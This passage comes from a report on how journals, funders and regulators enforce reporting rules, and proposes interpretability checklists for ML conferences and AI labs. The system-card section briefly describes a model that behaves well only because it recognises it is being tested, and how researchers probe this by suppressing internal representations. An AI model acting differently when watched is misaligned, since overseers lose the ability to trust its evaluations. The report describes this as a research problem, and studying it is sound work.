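A checklist can limit which problems a check finds. The researchers report anecdotally that MechEvalAgent found more problems without a checklist, because it could explore other aspects of the work. They kept the list because it made the verdicts comparable. A conference could ask for a check of fixed items followed by an open search for other problems.

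Automated checking takes about an hour per project, so a conference could also use it to run part of the study that Dudda and colleagues could not find. An agent could rerun the code for several hundred papers from before and after the conference introduced a checklist, and people could review a sample of the verdicts. This would measure reproducibility, but measuring replicability would take more work, because MechEvalAgent's test of whether a finding extends to a new model requires only one successful example and allows the agent up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset.

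## How journals and funders enforced reporting rules

Reporting checks achieve little unless whoever runs them can penalize violations. Journals can refuse to publish a paper, funders can withhold money, and regulators can impose fines. In medicine, all three have had these powers for years but have used them much less often than their rules allow.

### Journals that mention a guideline and journals that require it

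Shamseer, Hopewell and colleagues (*Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, 2016) read the instructions that 168 leading medical journals gave authors in 2014. Of the 106 journals that mentioned CONSORT, 44 required authors to follow it, 56 only recommended it, and six were unclear. Thirty-eight required a completed form, which is 36% of the journals that mentioned CONSORT and 23% of all 168.

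The share of leading journals that mentioned CONSORT rose from 22% in 2003 to 38% in 2007 and 63% in 2014. The share that required the form grew proportionally faster, from 10% in 2007 to 23% in 2014. Some journals had apparently not reviewed their instructions for years. In 2014, eleven still cited the 2001 version of CONSORT and two cited the 1996 original, although CONSORT had been revised in 2010.

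In 2022 and 2023, Wang and colleagues examined 559 journals from 11 publishers and found that 410 (73%) mentioned at least one of five major guidelines and 287 (51%) mentioned CONSORT. The CONSORT figure doesn't show a decline since 2014, because this sample was broader and included journals that publish few trials. Every journal from the JAMA Network, the Lancet Group and PLOS mentioned CONSORT, but only 18 of 96 Taylor & Francis journals mentioned any of the five guidelines. Even among the 47 journals on the endorser list for PRISMA, the guideline for systematic reviews, only ten mentioned it to authors.

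It is hard to find out who checks the forms. Wang and colleagues looked for signs of checking in published peer reviews. Four of 331 reviews at *BMC Medicine* and 20 of 326 at *PLOS Medicine* mentioned CONSORT. Many of the papers were not trials, so the rates for trials alone must be higher. At *Trials*, the journal that hired expert reviewers, 45% of 728 reviews mentioned SPIRIT, the guideline for trial protocols.

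A few journals do hold papers back. Shamseer and colleagues quote one that would not send a trial to reviewers until the authors had supplied the CONSORT form. The *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* tells authors it will verify adherence and publish the completed form with the article. Readers can then check the answers too, although the mismatches that Blanco and colleagues found in 2018 came from journals that published their forms.

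There is some evidence that active enforcement works better than a line in the instructions. Shamseer and colleagues describe a study of CONSORT's separate guideline for abstracts, which found that abstracts were more complete in journals that took active steps, such as emailing authors to ask for a revision, than in journals that did not. Similarly, in the *BMJ Open* trial, an expert's specific requests improved papers whose authors had already completed a form.

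### The journal editors' registration rule

The best-known case of journals acting together is trial registration. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members edit leading medical journals, announced that they would stop publishing trials that were missing from a public registry. Researchers who began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 had to register their trial by the day the first patient joined. Those with trials already under way had until 13 September that year.

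The threat had a quick effect. Bhatt (2008) reports in *Registration of clinical trials* that drug companies and researchers at first resisted, fearing extra work and damage to competition, but then complied in large numbers. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* found that registrations in a Japanese registry peaked around the September deadline, as they did in the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. Monthly registrations in Japan then stayed below 40 for about two and a half years. Much of the peak was therefore probably a backlog of existing trials.

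Compliance remained incomplete. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that the share of published randomised trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Some of those registrations came too late to commit researchers to an outcome. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* reports that researchers had registered only 64% of 1,091 trials in advance. The trials came from seven California universities and finished between 2014 and 2017.

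One weakness of enforcement by journals is that authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. In *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026) followed 176 trials submitted to *The BMJ* between 2019 and 2021 without proper advance registration. Most of the teams had registered late, by a median of 193 days, and 23 had not registered at all. *The BMJ* published one of the 176, after its authors explained that their first attempt to register had failed because of a wrong email address. Other journals published 154. Of the 155 published trials, 96 appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations.

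Blanco and colleagues describe these as trials that *The BMJ* rejected because of their registration, but they don't report the reason for each rejection, and the journal rejects most submissions anyway. Whatever *The BMJ*'s reasons, the other journals published trials of a kind they had said they would refuse. Only 24 of the 155 published papers openly admitted the problem. Another ten gave both the registration and enrolment dates, so an attentive reader could work it out.

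The ICMJE has no way to check whether journals follow its recommendations. It used to list the journals that claimed to follow them, but dropped the list in April 2025 because of doubts about its accuracy.

*The BMJ* also asked authors whether they had registered in advance. Of 72 teams that had registered late and answered the question, 60 (83%) said yes. Some of them may have misunderstood, since the question was optional and did not define advance registration, and US law allows registration up to 21 days after the first participant enrols. Blanco and colleagues recommend asking for the dates of registration and first enrolment and a link to the registry entry, so that an editor can compare the dates without relying on the authors' judgement. This check can still fail, because some authors have changed the start date in the registry to make a late registration look early.

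### The US law on posting results

A 2007 US law goes further by requiring trial results to be posted, whether or not a journal publishes them. It covers most trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* lists the main exceptions, which include first-stage (phase 1) drug trials, small feasibility studies of devices, and trials of behavioural treatments. The trial's sponsor, usually the company or university that started it, must post the results unless it passes that duty to the lead researcher. Results are normally due a year after researchers collect the last data on the main outcome.

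*Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) gives the maximum fine as $14,724 per study per day, or about $5.4 million for a year's delay. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists the steps the agency must take first. It sends a "pre-notice" asking for voluntary correction, then reviews the case and may issue a formal notice of noncompliance. If the sponsor does not correct the problem within 30 days of that notice, the FDA can seek a fine.

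The FDA has rarely gone beyond the first step, a pre-notice. By April 2026, it had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. It had not imposed any fines, according to *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a 2026 summary by the law firm McDermott. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency refused campaigners' petition for fines but agreed to publish its pre-notices.

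In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. It had just sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. At its past rate of about 18 pre-notices a year, the agency would need more than 160 years to send one for each of those trials. The agency may be getting stricter. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that two more companies received noncompliance letters in October. European regulators have also begun to enforce their rules on publishing results, according to GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026).

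The FDA's figure includes late results. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* cites earlier research in which many trials reported their results late or never. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* found that the median time to post results fell from 29 months in 2007 to 10 months in 2020. The true drop is smaller if the slowest recent trials had not yet posted results when the researchers collected their data.

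The law had its best results in trials that companies used to win drug approval. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that the law did not cover and for all 41 that it did. Before the law, 10 of 29 trials without a positive result went unpublished, and journals published another 7 with a misleading interpretation. Afterwards, journals published all 6 such trials, 1 of them with a misleading interpretation. The change in posting is clear, but six trials are too few to say much about publication.

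These sponsors had a strong reason to comply. As McDermott notes, a company that applies to sell a product must certify that it has met the registry's requirements, so it has to address compliance while the FDA is still reviewing the drug. Of the covered trials, 78% had results in the registry within 30 days of approval. A company that abandons a drug after a failed trial never has to make this certification, and its results may be the ones that other researchers most need.

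Publicity can also put pressure on institutions and sponsors. Keyes and colleagues report that the news outlet STAT published the compliance records of 40 institutions, and that a follow-up found compliance had risen substantially at the same institutions. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science runs a public tracker that names sponsors with overdue trials, because the FDA does not track compliance publicly (*Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*). Neither example had a control group, and new federal rules took effect during the same years.

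### Conditions on grants

Funders can act before an experiment begins, when researchers can still change its design. Since 2016, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, has required most grant applicants to discuss the weaknesses of earlier research and explain how their own design will avoid bias. Applicants must also say how they will account for sex differences and confirm the identity of key materials, such as cell lines. Outside reviewers take this into account when they score the application, so a poor answer can lose the team its grant. Since January 2025, reviewers have given a single combined score for rigour and feasibility. But they are judging a plan, which researchers may abandon once they have the money.

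Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) holds back part of a grant until the team delivers its final report. If the report doesn't arrive, the funder can withhold the last payment and would not need to investigate anyone or bring a legal case. Somebody still has to read the report to check whether it is complete and accurate. The NIH and NIHR policies each apply to most of the funder's projects, which leaves no obvious comparison group for measuring their effect.

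Other grant conditions have had little visible effect. In 2013, Britain's Medical Research Council began requiring its grantees to use a specific registry. *Challenges for funders in monitoring compliance with policies on clinical trials registration* found that all 175 of the council's trials were in some public registry, but that the new condition had not discernibly changed which one researchers chose. In April 2007, Japan's health ministry made registration a condition of applying for its grants, but monthly registrations in the Japanese registry stayed low for another year. Perhaps too few trials depended on those grants for the condition to matter.

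The NIH has struggled to monitor the trials it funds. A 2022 government audit concluded that the agency had not ensured that all of them met federal reporting rules. Keyes and colleagues report that it has since sent more than 300 letters about possible noncompliance to institutions that hold its grants. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors* lists withholding grant money among the sanctions for missing results.

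### What the effective rules had in common

The table compares the main rules. The figures for registration and results show what happened under each rule, and other changes may have contributed.

| Rule | Who checks | Cost of breaking it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT form | Journal staff or reviewers, if anyone | Delay or a request to revise | Little from the form alone, more where someone follows up |
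| ICMJE registration rule | Each journal's editors | Rejection by that journal | Registered share of published trials rose from 25% to 52% in ten years |
| US law on results | FDA | Up to $14,724 a day, but no fines so far | About 70% of covered trials have results |
| The same law, for trials behind a drug approval | FDA, with the sponsor certifying compliance | Possible trouble with the application | All 41 covered trials in one study had results |
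| NIH rigour requirements | Grant reviewers | A lower score | No clear comparison |
| NIHR's final payment | NIHR staff | Loss of the money held back | No clear comparison |

Rules worked best when researchers were still waiting for a decision from the body that enforced them. A drug company wants approval, and an author whose paper is under revision at *Nature* wants an acceptance. Both will do extra work to get it that they might not do afterward. The FDA has little of this leverage over a university whose trial ended years ago, so it has to threaten a fine, which sponsors have good reason to doubt it will impose.

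The size of the penalty mattered less than its likelihood. If a sponsor had, hypothetically, a one in 10,000 chance of a $5.4 million fine, its expected cost would be $540, which is less than the cost of the staff time needed to post the results. An agency that has never fined anyone can't expect sponsors to assume the odds are much higher. Rejection by a journal is more certain, but authors can submit the paper elsewhere and lose only the advantage of publishing in the first journal over the one that accepts it. *The BMJ* could enforce its rule strictly and still have little effect on trials that other journals were willing to publish.

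Registration and results posting are also easier to check than most reporting items. A clerk can see whether a trial was registered before enrolment began, or whether its results page is empty. Some items on an interpretability checklist are just as easy to check, such as a link to working code or a stated number of seeds. But experts may disagree about whether a null control was strong enough, and no penalty can settle that.

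### The burden on small groups

The main objection to strict enforcement is that it favours institutions with staff to handle the paperwork. There is good evidence that small and poorly funded teams break the rules more often. In the *BMJ* study, Blanco and colleagues compared 239 trials that lacked proper advance registration with 239 that had it. Of the trials without proper registration, 45 had no funding or gave no information about it, compared with 11 of the properly registered trials, and 31 had five or fewer authors, compared with nine. Trials with more than 500 participants were also more common in the group without proper registration, so trial size was a poor guide.

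Keyes and colleagues surveyed 162 US academic institutions in 2023 about the staff who manage trial registration and results. Institutions with more than 1,000 trial records had a median of one full-time employee for this work, while those with fewer than 100 had 0.05, or about two hours a week. The small institutions did not clearly have fewer staff per trial, since 0.05 of an employee for 50 records is the same ratio as one employee for 1,000. But someone who does the job for two hours a week has little chance to become good at it. Small institutions were also less likely to have an electronic system for tracking deadlines (28%, against 82% of the largest).

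The survey doesn't show whether the small institutions complied less, and its respondents were probably more attentive to the rules than non-respondents. But it found that institutions had responded to pressure by hiring staff. Median staffing had risen from 0.08 of an employee to 0.5 since a survey in 2016–17, and 55% of institutions could now penalise researchers who failed to register or report. The Medical University of South Carolina nearly doubled its compliance within a year of taking several steps, including hiring a full-time administrator, which a small research group could not easily do.

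Enforcement has also fallen on the less powerful. The eight formal notices on the FDA's list went to two individual doctors, a foundation and five companies, none among the largest drug makers. Eight cases are too few to establish a bias, and large companies may have responded to the earlier pre-notices. But when a regulator acts against a few offenders to deter the rest, it is likely to catch those without a compliance department.

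Speich, Schroter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers* that nearly every method of improving adherence needs extra resources from the journal, which smaller journals are unlikely to find. Asking authors for a form is the exception, which helps explain why it is popular despite its weak results. The *BMJ Open* check, at nearly an hour and a half per manuscript, would take too much time for a journal that volunteers run in their spare time.

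Exempting small groups would reduce the burden, but it would also lift the rule from the groups that break it most. Helping them comply seems better. Of the institutions that Keyes and colleagues surveyed, 35% already used a shared checklist tool for compliance. A funder could also pay for administrators who serve several institutions, and editors could look up registration dates instead of sending authors another form.

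The seriousness of the objection depends on what the rule requires. Stating which ablation method a paper used takes a two-person team no longer than it takes a large laboratory, and a small team may find it easier because one person ran all the experiments. Requiring authors to train several new models is much harder on a group without the computing power. If authors can answer "not done, for lack of computing power" without an automatic penalty, a small group can comply with little effort.

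## How conferences could require and check an interpretability checklist

Machine-learning conferences have the same leverage over authors that made some medical reporting rules effective, because everyone who submits a paper is waiting for their decision. They can also reject a paper for breaking their rules, whatever its scientific merit (a "desk rejection"). Some already collect checklists, but neither the 2025 NeurIPS form nor the one that ACL conferences use has a question on causal claims about a model's internal parts.

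### The rules in 2026

In its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) requires a completed checklist with every paper. It warns in the form's instructions that it will desk-reject papers without one. Reviewers can see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes the final form with each accepted paper. NeurIPS invites but doesn't require reviewers to use the form, and it tells them that a No answer is typically not grounds for rejection. For violations of its ethics code, NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication and inform the authors' institutions. It could presumably treat a deliberately false answer as a violation.

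ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for EMNLP and other conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), has more explicit penalties. It says in its call for papers that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to desk rejection, and in its checklist guidelines that it will reject submissions that systematically fail to cite relevant sections or justify their answers. It doesn't appear to have published how often it rejects papers for either reason. The self-contradictory forms from EMNLP 2025 suggest that enforcement is loose.

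ICML and ICLR, two other leading machine-learning conferences, have more general rules. ICML's 2026 author instructions don't mention a checklist, but the conference encourages authors to submit code and considers its availability when deciding on papers. For 2027, ICLR requires a statement on AI use but only recommends a paragraph on reproducibility.

Conferences impose severe penalties for violations that software can find. Many submissions to ICLR 2026 cited works that don't exist, a common fault in text from language models. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) explains that software compared references with bibliographic databases and flagged the doubtful ones. The software made many mistakes, such as flagging references whose foreign-language titles had been translated, so at least three people examined each flagged submission, and authors could appeal. ICLR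 desk-rejected 779 of about 19,500 submissions that year for violations of all kinds.

ACL went further and removed more than 100 papers it had already accepted (*ACL Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References*, ACL, 2026). NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, from its position paper track under its policy on AI use.

A person can usually confirm in a few minutes that a reference doesn't exist, but not that a null control was too weak. Conferences would need very clear checklist items before they could reject interpretability papers for false answers on this scale.

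### One interpretability paper and its form

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, a 2026 paper by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, includes a completed 2025 NeurIPS checklist. In five of seven families of language models, the researchers found that layers tend to reverse part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. To test whether the previous layer's contribution causes this reversal, they scaled it to between zero and twice its normal size. The next layer opposed larger contributions more strongly.

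The form has 16 questions on subjects such as limitations, code, error bars, computing resources and human participants. The authors answered "NA" to seven of them. No question covers interventions on a model or the controls for them. The closest is the question on limitations. Its guidance encourages authors to point out strong assumptions, but its examples, such as a setting without noise, come from statistics and theory.

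Readers of this paper would need to know whether the scaling pushes the model into states it doesn't normally reach. The researchers acknowledge that extreme scaling values do. When they removed a layer's contribution, the next layer sometimes boosted it instead of opposing it, and they note that this may come from an unrelated self-repair mechanism. Readers would also need to know whether the next layer opposes a random vector of the same length. If it does, it may be reacting to any large addition rather than correcting the earlier layer's contribution in particular.

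The paper also proposes that one layer produces candidate features and the next filters out the unsuitable ones, but the researchers write that they "do not explicitly test" this hypothesis. When the form asks whether the abstract and introduction match the results, they answer that they state exactly what their experiments showed. An interpretability checklist could include an item for untested explanations, so readers would find the admission without searching the paper.

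The general form also has no place to record the researchers' controls, so they get no credit for them. They compared the pattern with two random baselines, and they report that it is absent from untrained models and emerges during training. Other interpretability papers have lacked controls of this sort.

Some of the checklist answers in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* needed a second look. The authors answered No on releasing code, explaining that the experiments are quick to reimplement, but the paper's first page links to the code. Perhaps they released it later and forgot to update the form. They also answered NA to the question about experimental settings, although the paper's counts depend on a chosen cut-off for what qualifies as a correction. On the paper's 2025 form, NA can mean either "not applicable" or "not available". An interpretability checklist should separate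 these, because a control that does not apply is very different from one that has no reported result.

### Where to put the questions

NeurIPS could add Lin and Liu's questions about causal claims to its general checklist with little more than a template edit. But most authors would have nothing to report, and a series of irrelevant questions may encourage them to answer without reading. ICLR and ICML would first have to introduce a form.

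Conferences could put the interpretability checklist in a separate form that opens only for the papers that need it. ACL Rolling Review has already moved its own checklist out of the main submission form. It explains in its guidance for authors that the main form could not hide irrelevant questions, which made the checklist needlessly long and error-prone. Authors can now skip whole sections. They can also label a submission "Model analysis & interpretability", along with any other contribution types that apply, and an interpretability form could open when they choose that label. NeurIPS has five contribution types, but none is specific to interpretability.

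The form should open when authors answer Yes to a question about what they did, such as "Did you change a model's activations or weights in order to explain its behaviour?" Authors could easily avoid a form that opened only when they declared a causal claim. The Berkeley researchers would have to answer Yes to the question about what they did. Authors who draw a causal conclusion from a probe alone could truthfully answer No, so area chairs, the senior researchers who supervise reviewers, should also be able to request the form.

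A specialist workshop could test the questions on a smaller scale. Suitable venues include BlackboxNLP (a workshop on analysing language models) and the mechanistic interpretability workshops held alongside larger conferences. Their reviewers know the methods, and the organisers could have two people check each form, then rewrite the questions on which the two disagree. NeurIPS lets authors submit a paper both to the conference and to a workshop that has no formal proceedings, so some authors would see the questions while they could still run a missing control.

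A workshop has less power over authors, however, because rejection does them little harm. Its participants may also care more about good methods than most researchers do, which would make the form look more effective than it is. A workshop trial can therefore help improve the form's wording, but it is a poor test of how authors would behave under a mandate.

After that, a triggered form at a main conference seems the best choice. The general form could still include one or two questions that apply to almost any paper, such as which explanations in the abstract the authors did not test.

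### Which papers to check

The *BMJ Open* expert needed 87 minutes per manuscript. At that pace, checking 500 interpretability submissions would take 725 hours. The 500 is an assumed figure, equal to about 2.6% of ICLR's submissions for 2026. Rerunning the code as well would take about 1,675 hours, at the pace of MechEvalAgent's human judges on human projects.

The checks would add little to the work of a large conference. For ICLR 2026, 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, so 500 checks would increase the number of tasks by less than 1%. Finding people who know the methods well enough may be harder than finding the time. If 100 qualified people checked five papers each, each person would spend just over seven hours.

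A conference could reduce the work by checking fewer papers. The table assumes 87 minutes per paper, ICLR's 2026 acceptance rate of 27.4%, and software that flags 30% of submissions, which is an invented figure.

| Papers checked | Number | Expert hours | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 500 | 725 | Needs many qualified checkers |
| A random tenth | 50 | 73 | Gives most authors no feedback |
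| Accepted papers only | 137 | 199 | Too late to inform reviewers |
| Papers that software flags | 150 | 218 | Misses false answers that look convincing |

Random audits work mainly by deterrence, by making a false Yes more damaging to a paper's chance of acceptance than an honest No. An average ICLR submission has a 27% chance of acceptance, so desk rejection lowers its chance by about 27 percentage points. If authors expect an honest No to lower it by 2 points, a 7% chance of discovery is enough to make lying the worse choice. If they expect a drop of 10 points, the chance of discovery has to be about 37%.

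Suppose a checker spots 70% of the false answers in the papers they examine. The conference would have to audit about 10% of papers if an honest No loses a paper 2 points, and about 52% if it loses 10. The conference could therefore avoid most of the auditing by convincing authors that reviewers will not punish an honest No.

Checking accepted papers deters false answers more than checking the same number of random submissions. If reviewers were going to reject a paper anyway, its authors lose nothing more when someone finds a false answer, unless the conference also bans them. Checking all 137 accepted papers covers every paper that could lose its acceptance. Checking 137 random submissions would take just as long but cover only about 38 of them.

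The drawback is that this check comes late. ACL found the invented references while checking the final versions of accepted papers, when some authors might already have arranged travel. It later decided that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process. If an interpretability form is incomplete, a conference could instead accept the paper on condition that the authors supply the missing result or narrow the claim within, say, two weeks.

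Checking during review would let authors respond before the decision, but conferences differ in what responses they allow. ICLR lets authors revise their papers during a two-week public discussion. ACL Rolling Review allows minor new experiments in answer to a reviewer's question, such as a new ablation or a comparison with a different baseline. NeurIPS permits new results in authors' replies but bases its decision on the original submission, and ICML doesn't accept a revised version at this stage. The specific requests that worked at *BMJ Open* would therefore fit ICLR or ACL Rolling Review best.

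Confidentiality is another reason to run software checks after papers are accepted. ACL could run an automated system on its accepted papers partly because they no longer had to be anonymous. NeurIPS forbids reviewers from giving submissions to language models it has not approved, so it would have to approve a system for these checks. Software could then test whether a link to the code works, or whether the section that authors cite in the checklist names an ablation method. ICLR's experience with references suggests that people would still have to confirm each problem before the conference rejected a paper.

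### Signed records of experiments

In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Mamadou Keita and Christopher Homan of the Rochester Institute of Technology propose that instead of relying on authors' own answers, conferences should require a record of each experiment that its authors can't alter or disown.

They also doubt that inspecting code afterwards is enough, citing a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences. Only 40% of the papers came with code or similar material, and 44% of that material ran, so about 18% of the papers had working code. Introducing committees to evaluate the material made no statistically significant difference to whether it was available or worked.

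Their tool, K-Veritas, runs alongside the authors' program. It records what the program prints, measures how hard the processors are working, and computes a hash (a short code that changes if anyone edits the files) of the source files. It then hashes the whole record and sends that hash to an outside server, which signs it with a key the authors never hold. Anyone can check the signature later. The data stays on the authors' machine.

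The server also logs every run under the tool, including failed ones. If a researcher tried five metrics in separate runs and reported only the best, the log would show five runs. Keita and Homan acknowledge that the log would miss experiments run outside the tool, and that someone who controls the operating system could feed the tool false readings. They argue that fabricating a result would still take more than editing text.

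They propose that conferences first offer a badge for signed records, then expect them, and finally require them for all empirical papers. They estimate that this would take three to eight years. The public registry held 43 records when they described it, all from 2026.

Keita and Homan concede that a bad experiment can produce genuine numbers. For example, a signed record would have confirmed the effect of the misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2, but it would not have supplied the missing comparison with the whole layer.

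Signed records may also be less informative about short experiments. One example in the registry took 1.8 seconds, which was too short for the tool to determine from processor activity whether real computation took place. The signature still tied the numbers to the code that printed them. Many patching experiments on small models are similarly short.

Conferences should therefore prioritize controls for interpretability papers. Signed records would also help when a paper's conclusion depends on a few runs that the authors might have selected.

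### A trial that ICLR could run

NeurIPS runs randomised experiments on its review process each year, with approval from an ethics board. A trial of an interpretability checklist could follow the same procedure, but ICLR would be a better place for it. ICLR's guidelines don't require a checklist, so half of the authors could submit without one under the normal rules. ICLR also lets authors revise their papers during the discussion and keeps withdrawn papers public. The trial could run at the 2028 conference at the earliest, since authors submitted their papers for 2027 in September.

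Suppose 500 submissions involve interventions on a model's internal parts. The organisers would randomly assign them to four equal groups, which would get the form, an expert check, both or neither. The experts would send authors specific requests early in the discussion period, while the authors still had time to run a short experiment.

The main outcome would be the share of papers whose last public version reports a suitable control for the main causal claim. The organisers would define "suitable" in advance for each method. For example, a paper about a learned direction might need whole-state patching, and a paper that uses ablation might need a comparison with randomly chosen components. Two assessors would score each paper without seeing the form or knowing which group the paper was in.

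A paper that says "we ran no control" would not count towards this outcome. The assessors would record such statements separately, because the trial should show whether authors did more or only disclosed more. At the Nature journals, most of the improvement came from admissions of this kind.

The assessors should also include rejected and withdrawn papers. Authors withdrew about a quarter of the submissions to ICLR 2026. If strict checks made some authors withdraw, leaving out their papers would make the checks look more effective than they were.

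The number of papers needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of unchecked papers with a suitable control and $p_2$ is the share of checked papers with one. The constants set the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from 30% to 42%, the trial would need about 247 papers in each group. The 500 papers would give 250 in each group, which is just enough. The 30% is a guess, which a workshop trial could replace with a measured rate.

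The same 500 papers would provide an equally large comparison between those with and without the form. They would be less useful for testing whether the form adds anything once an expert is checking, because that comparison would have only 125 papers on each side, enough to reliably detect differences of about 17 percentage points or more.

Checking 250 papers would take about 363 hours. If each assessor spent half an hour on each paper, scoring would take another 500 hours.

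Authors could also reduce the difference between the groups by sharing what they learned. ICLR allows one person to co-author up to 20 submissions, so the organisers should put papers that share an author in the same group, even though this would require a somewhat larger sample. ICLR's reviews are public, so the experts should send their requests privately until the discussion ends.

The trial would be too small to show whether more of the claims were true. But the organisers could count how often a control that an expert requested contradicted a paper's original claim, and how often the authors then changed that claim.

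## How AI labs and their funders could adopt reporting rules

A conference can require a checklist only for papers submitted to it, and much influential interpretability work never goes to a conference. AI companies publish it on their own websites, independent researchers post it on forums such as LessWrong, and some findings appear only in the documents that companies release with new models. No outside editor decides whether to accept this work, so none can require a completed checklist first.

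### Research that skips peer review

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes long papers and short notes on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. One long paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a way to follow a model's computation step by step. The researchers replace the multi-layer perceptrons in an 18-layer model with a more interpretable substitute trained to imitate them, then graph the steps that lead to an answer. The short notes are much less formal. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), the team shares early results and minor points it will probably never write up, and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

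Readers sometimes take informal work seriously. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its main evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If this is right, researchers may not need sparse autoencoders to untangle those concepts. Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis, and no conference checklist would have applied to it. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

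Some of this work does get reviewed. Lan and colleagues say that leading experts' studies benefit from rigorous internal verification, which the wider research community lacks. But outsiders can't see what the internal reviewers asked or whether the authors answered. For example, one of the *Circuits Updates* notes credits an editor, but readers can't tell from the credit what the editor checked.

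Criticism from outside is more public but still hard to find. Lan and colleagues complain that useful comments and small replications are scattered across Discord servers, Twitter threads and private messages. One contributor to the forum discussion *Where are the AI safety replications* admits to mentioning something in a Twitter comment without really publicising it. The same contributor spent three hours replicating parts of a new AI safety paper on the day it came out, far faster than a conference review.

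In a fuller test, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode replicated and extended the circuit-tracing work. Getting a method to work in several organisations is a better test than internal review, although Anthropic was testing its own method.

In late 2025, Jack Lindsey introduced an experiment in which researchers insert the activations for a concept into a running model and ask the model whether it detects the change. In a more independent test, reported in *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated such experiments on a wide range of models and found that other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection. But outsiders can't run the experiment on the leading companies' models, which are the most likely to be able to introspect. Shiller argues that researchers with special access now have to show that their models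 really are different.

The simplest remedy is for anyone who cites such work to say how it was reviewed. Barez and colleagues do this in their survey's overview diagram, using one colour for formally published research and another for work without peer review. This stops a lab-meeting remark from looking like a reviewed result, but it doesn't show which claims are true, since peer reviewers passed several of the flawed ones.

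### Interpretability as evidence in system cards

In a system card, a company describes a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. A model may behave well in a test only because it recognises the test, and interpretability can help with this problem, which ordinary tests can't easily solve. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described suppressing internal representations linked to this recognition and then measuring whether the model misbehaved more.

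Such an experiment needs the same controls as an academic paper. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test conversations normally and in 6% when researchers suppress its "this is a test" direction. The model appears to have been behaving well because it recognized the test. But if suppressing a random direction of the same size raises the rate to 5%, most of the increase comes from disturbing the model, not from suppressing that particular direction. A reader who sees only the 2% and 6% figures will probably draw the wrong conclusion.

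Outsiders can check whether the company reports such a control, explains how it chose the direction and states how many conversations it ran. They can't repeat the experiment, because customers can send prompts to a private model but can't change its activations. They can try the method on a model whose weights are public. If it fails there, they have reason to doubt the method, but success wouldn't confirm the company's claim about its own model.

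A mistaken finding in a system card could do more harm than one in a conference paper, because the company may rely on it when deciding whether to release the model. But the company writes and publishes the card itself, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

### What a lab could require of its own researchers

Labs already have a point at which someone can stop a publication. Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in an online comment that the company weighs each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities. Difficult cases go to a formal review for hazardous information. Reviewers assess the harm that publication might do, not whether the evidence supports the claim, but a lab could check a reporting form at the same stage.

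The head of the research team, or whoever approves the system card, could reject a finding if its reporting form was incomplete. No lab seems to have announced such a rejection, but outsiders wouldn't normally hear of one because the finding would not be published.

Labs have good reasons to keep early work informal. Researchers share minor results partly because it takes little time, and a long form would lead some to share nothing. Other teams would then repeat the same failed experiments. Speed also matters because a finding about a current model may be less useful by the time a conference has reviewed it. Lan and colleagues, who want common guidelines, still think the field benefited from its early flexibility.

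Confidentiality is a stronger objection for some kinds of information than for others. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Most checklist items reveal little of this. A competitor learns almost nothing about how to train a model from the replacement values in an ablation or the result for a random direction. But the prompts in a study of biological weapons could help malicious actors, so a company could reasonably describe those in general terms.

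### Assessors with inside access

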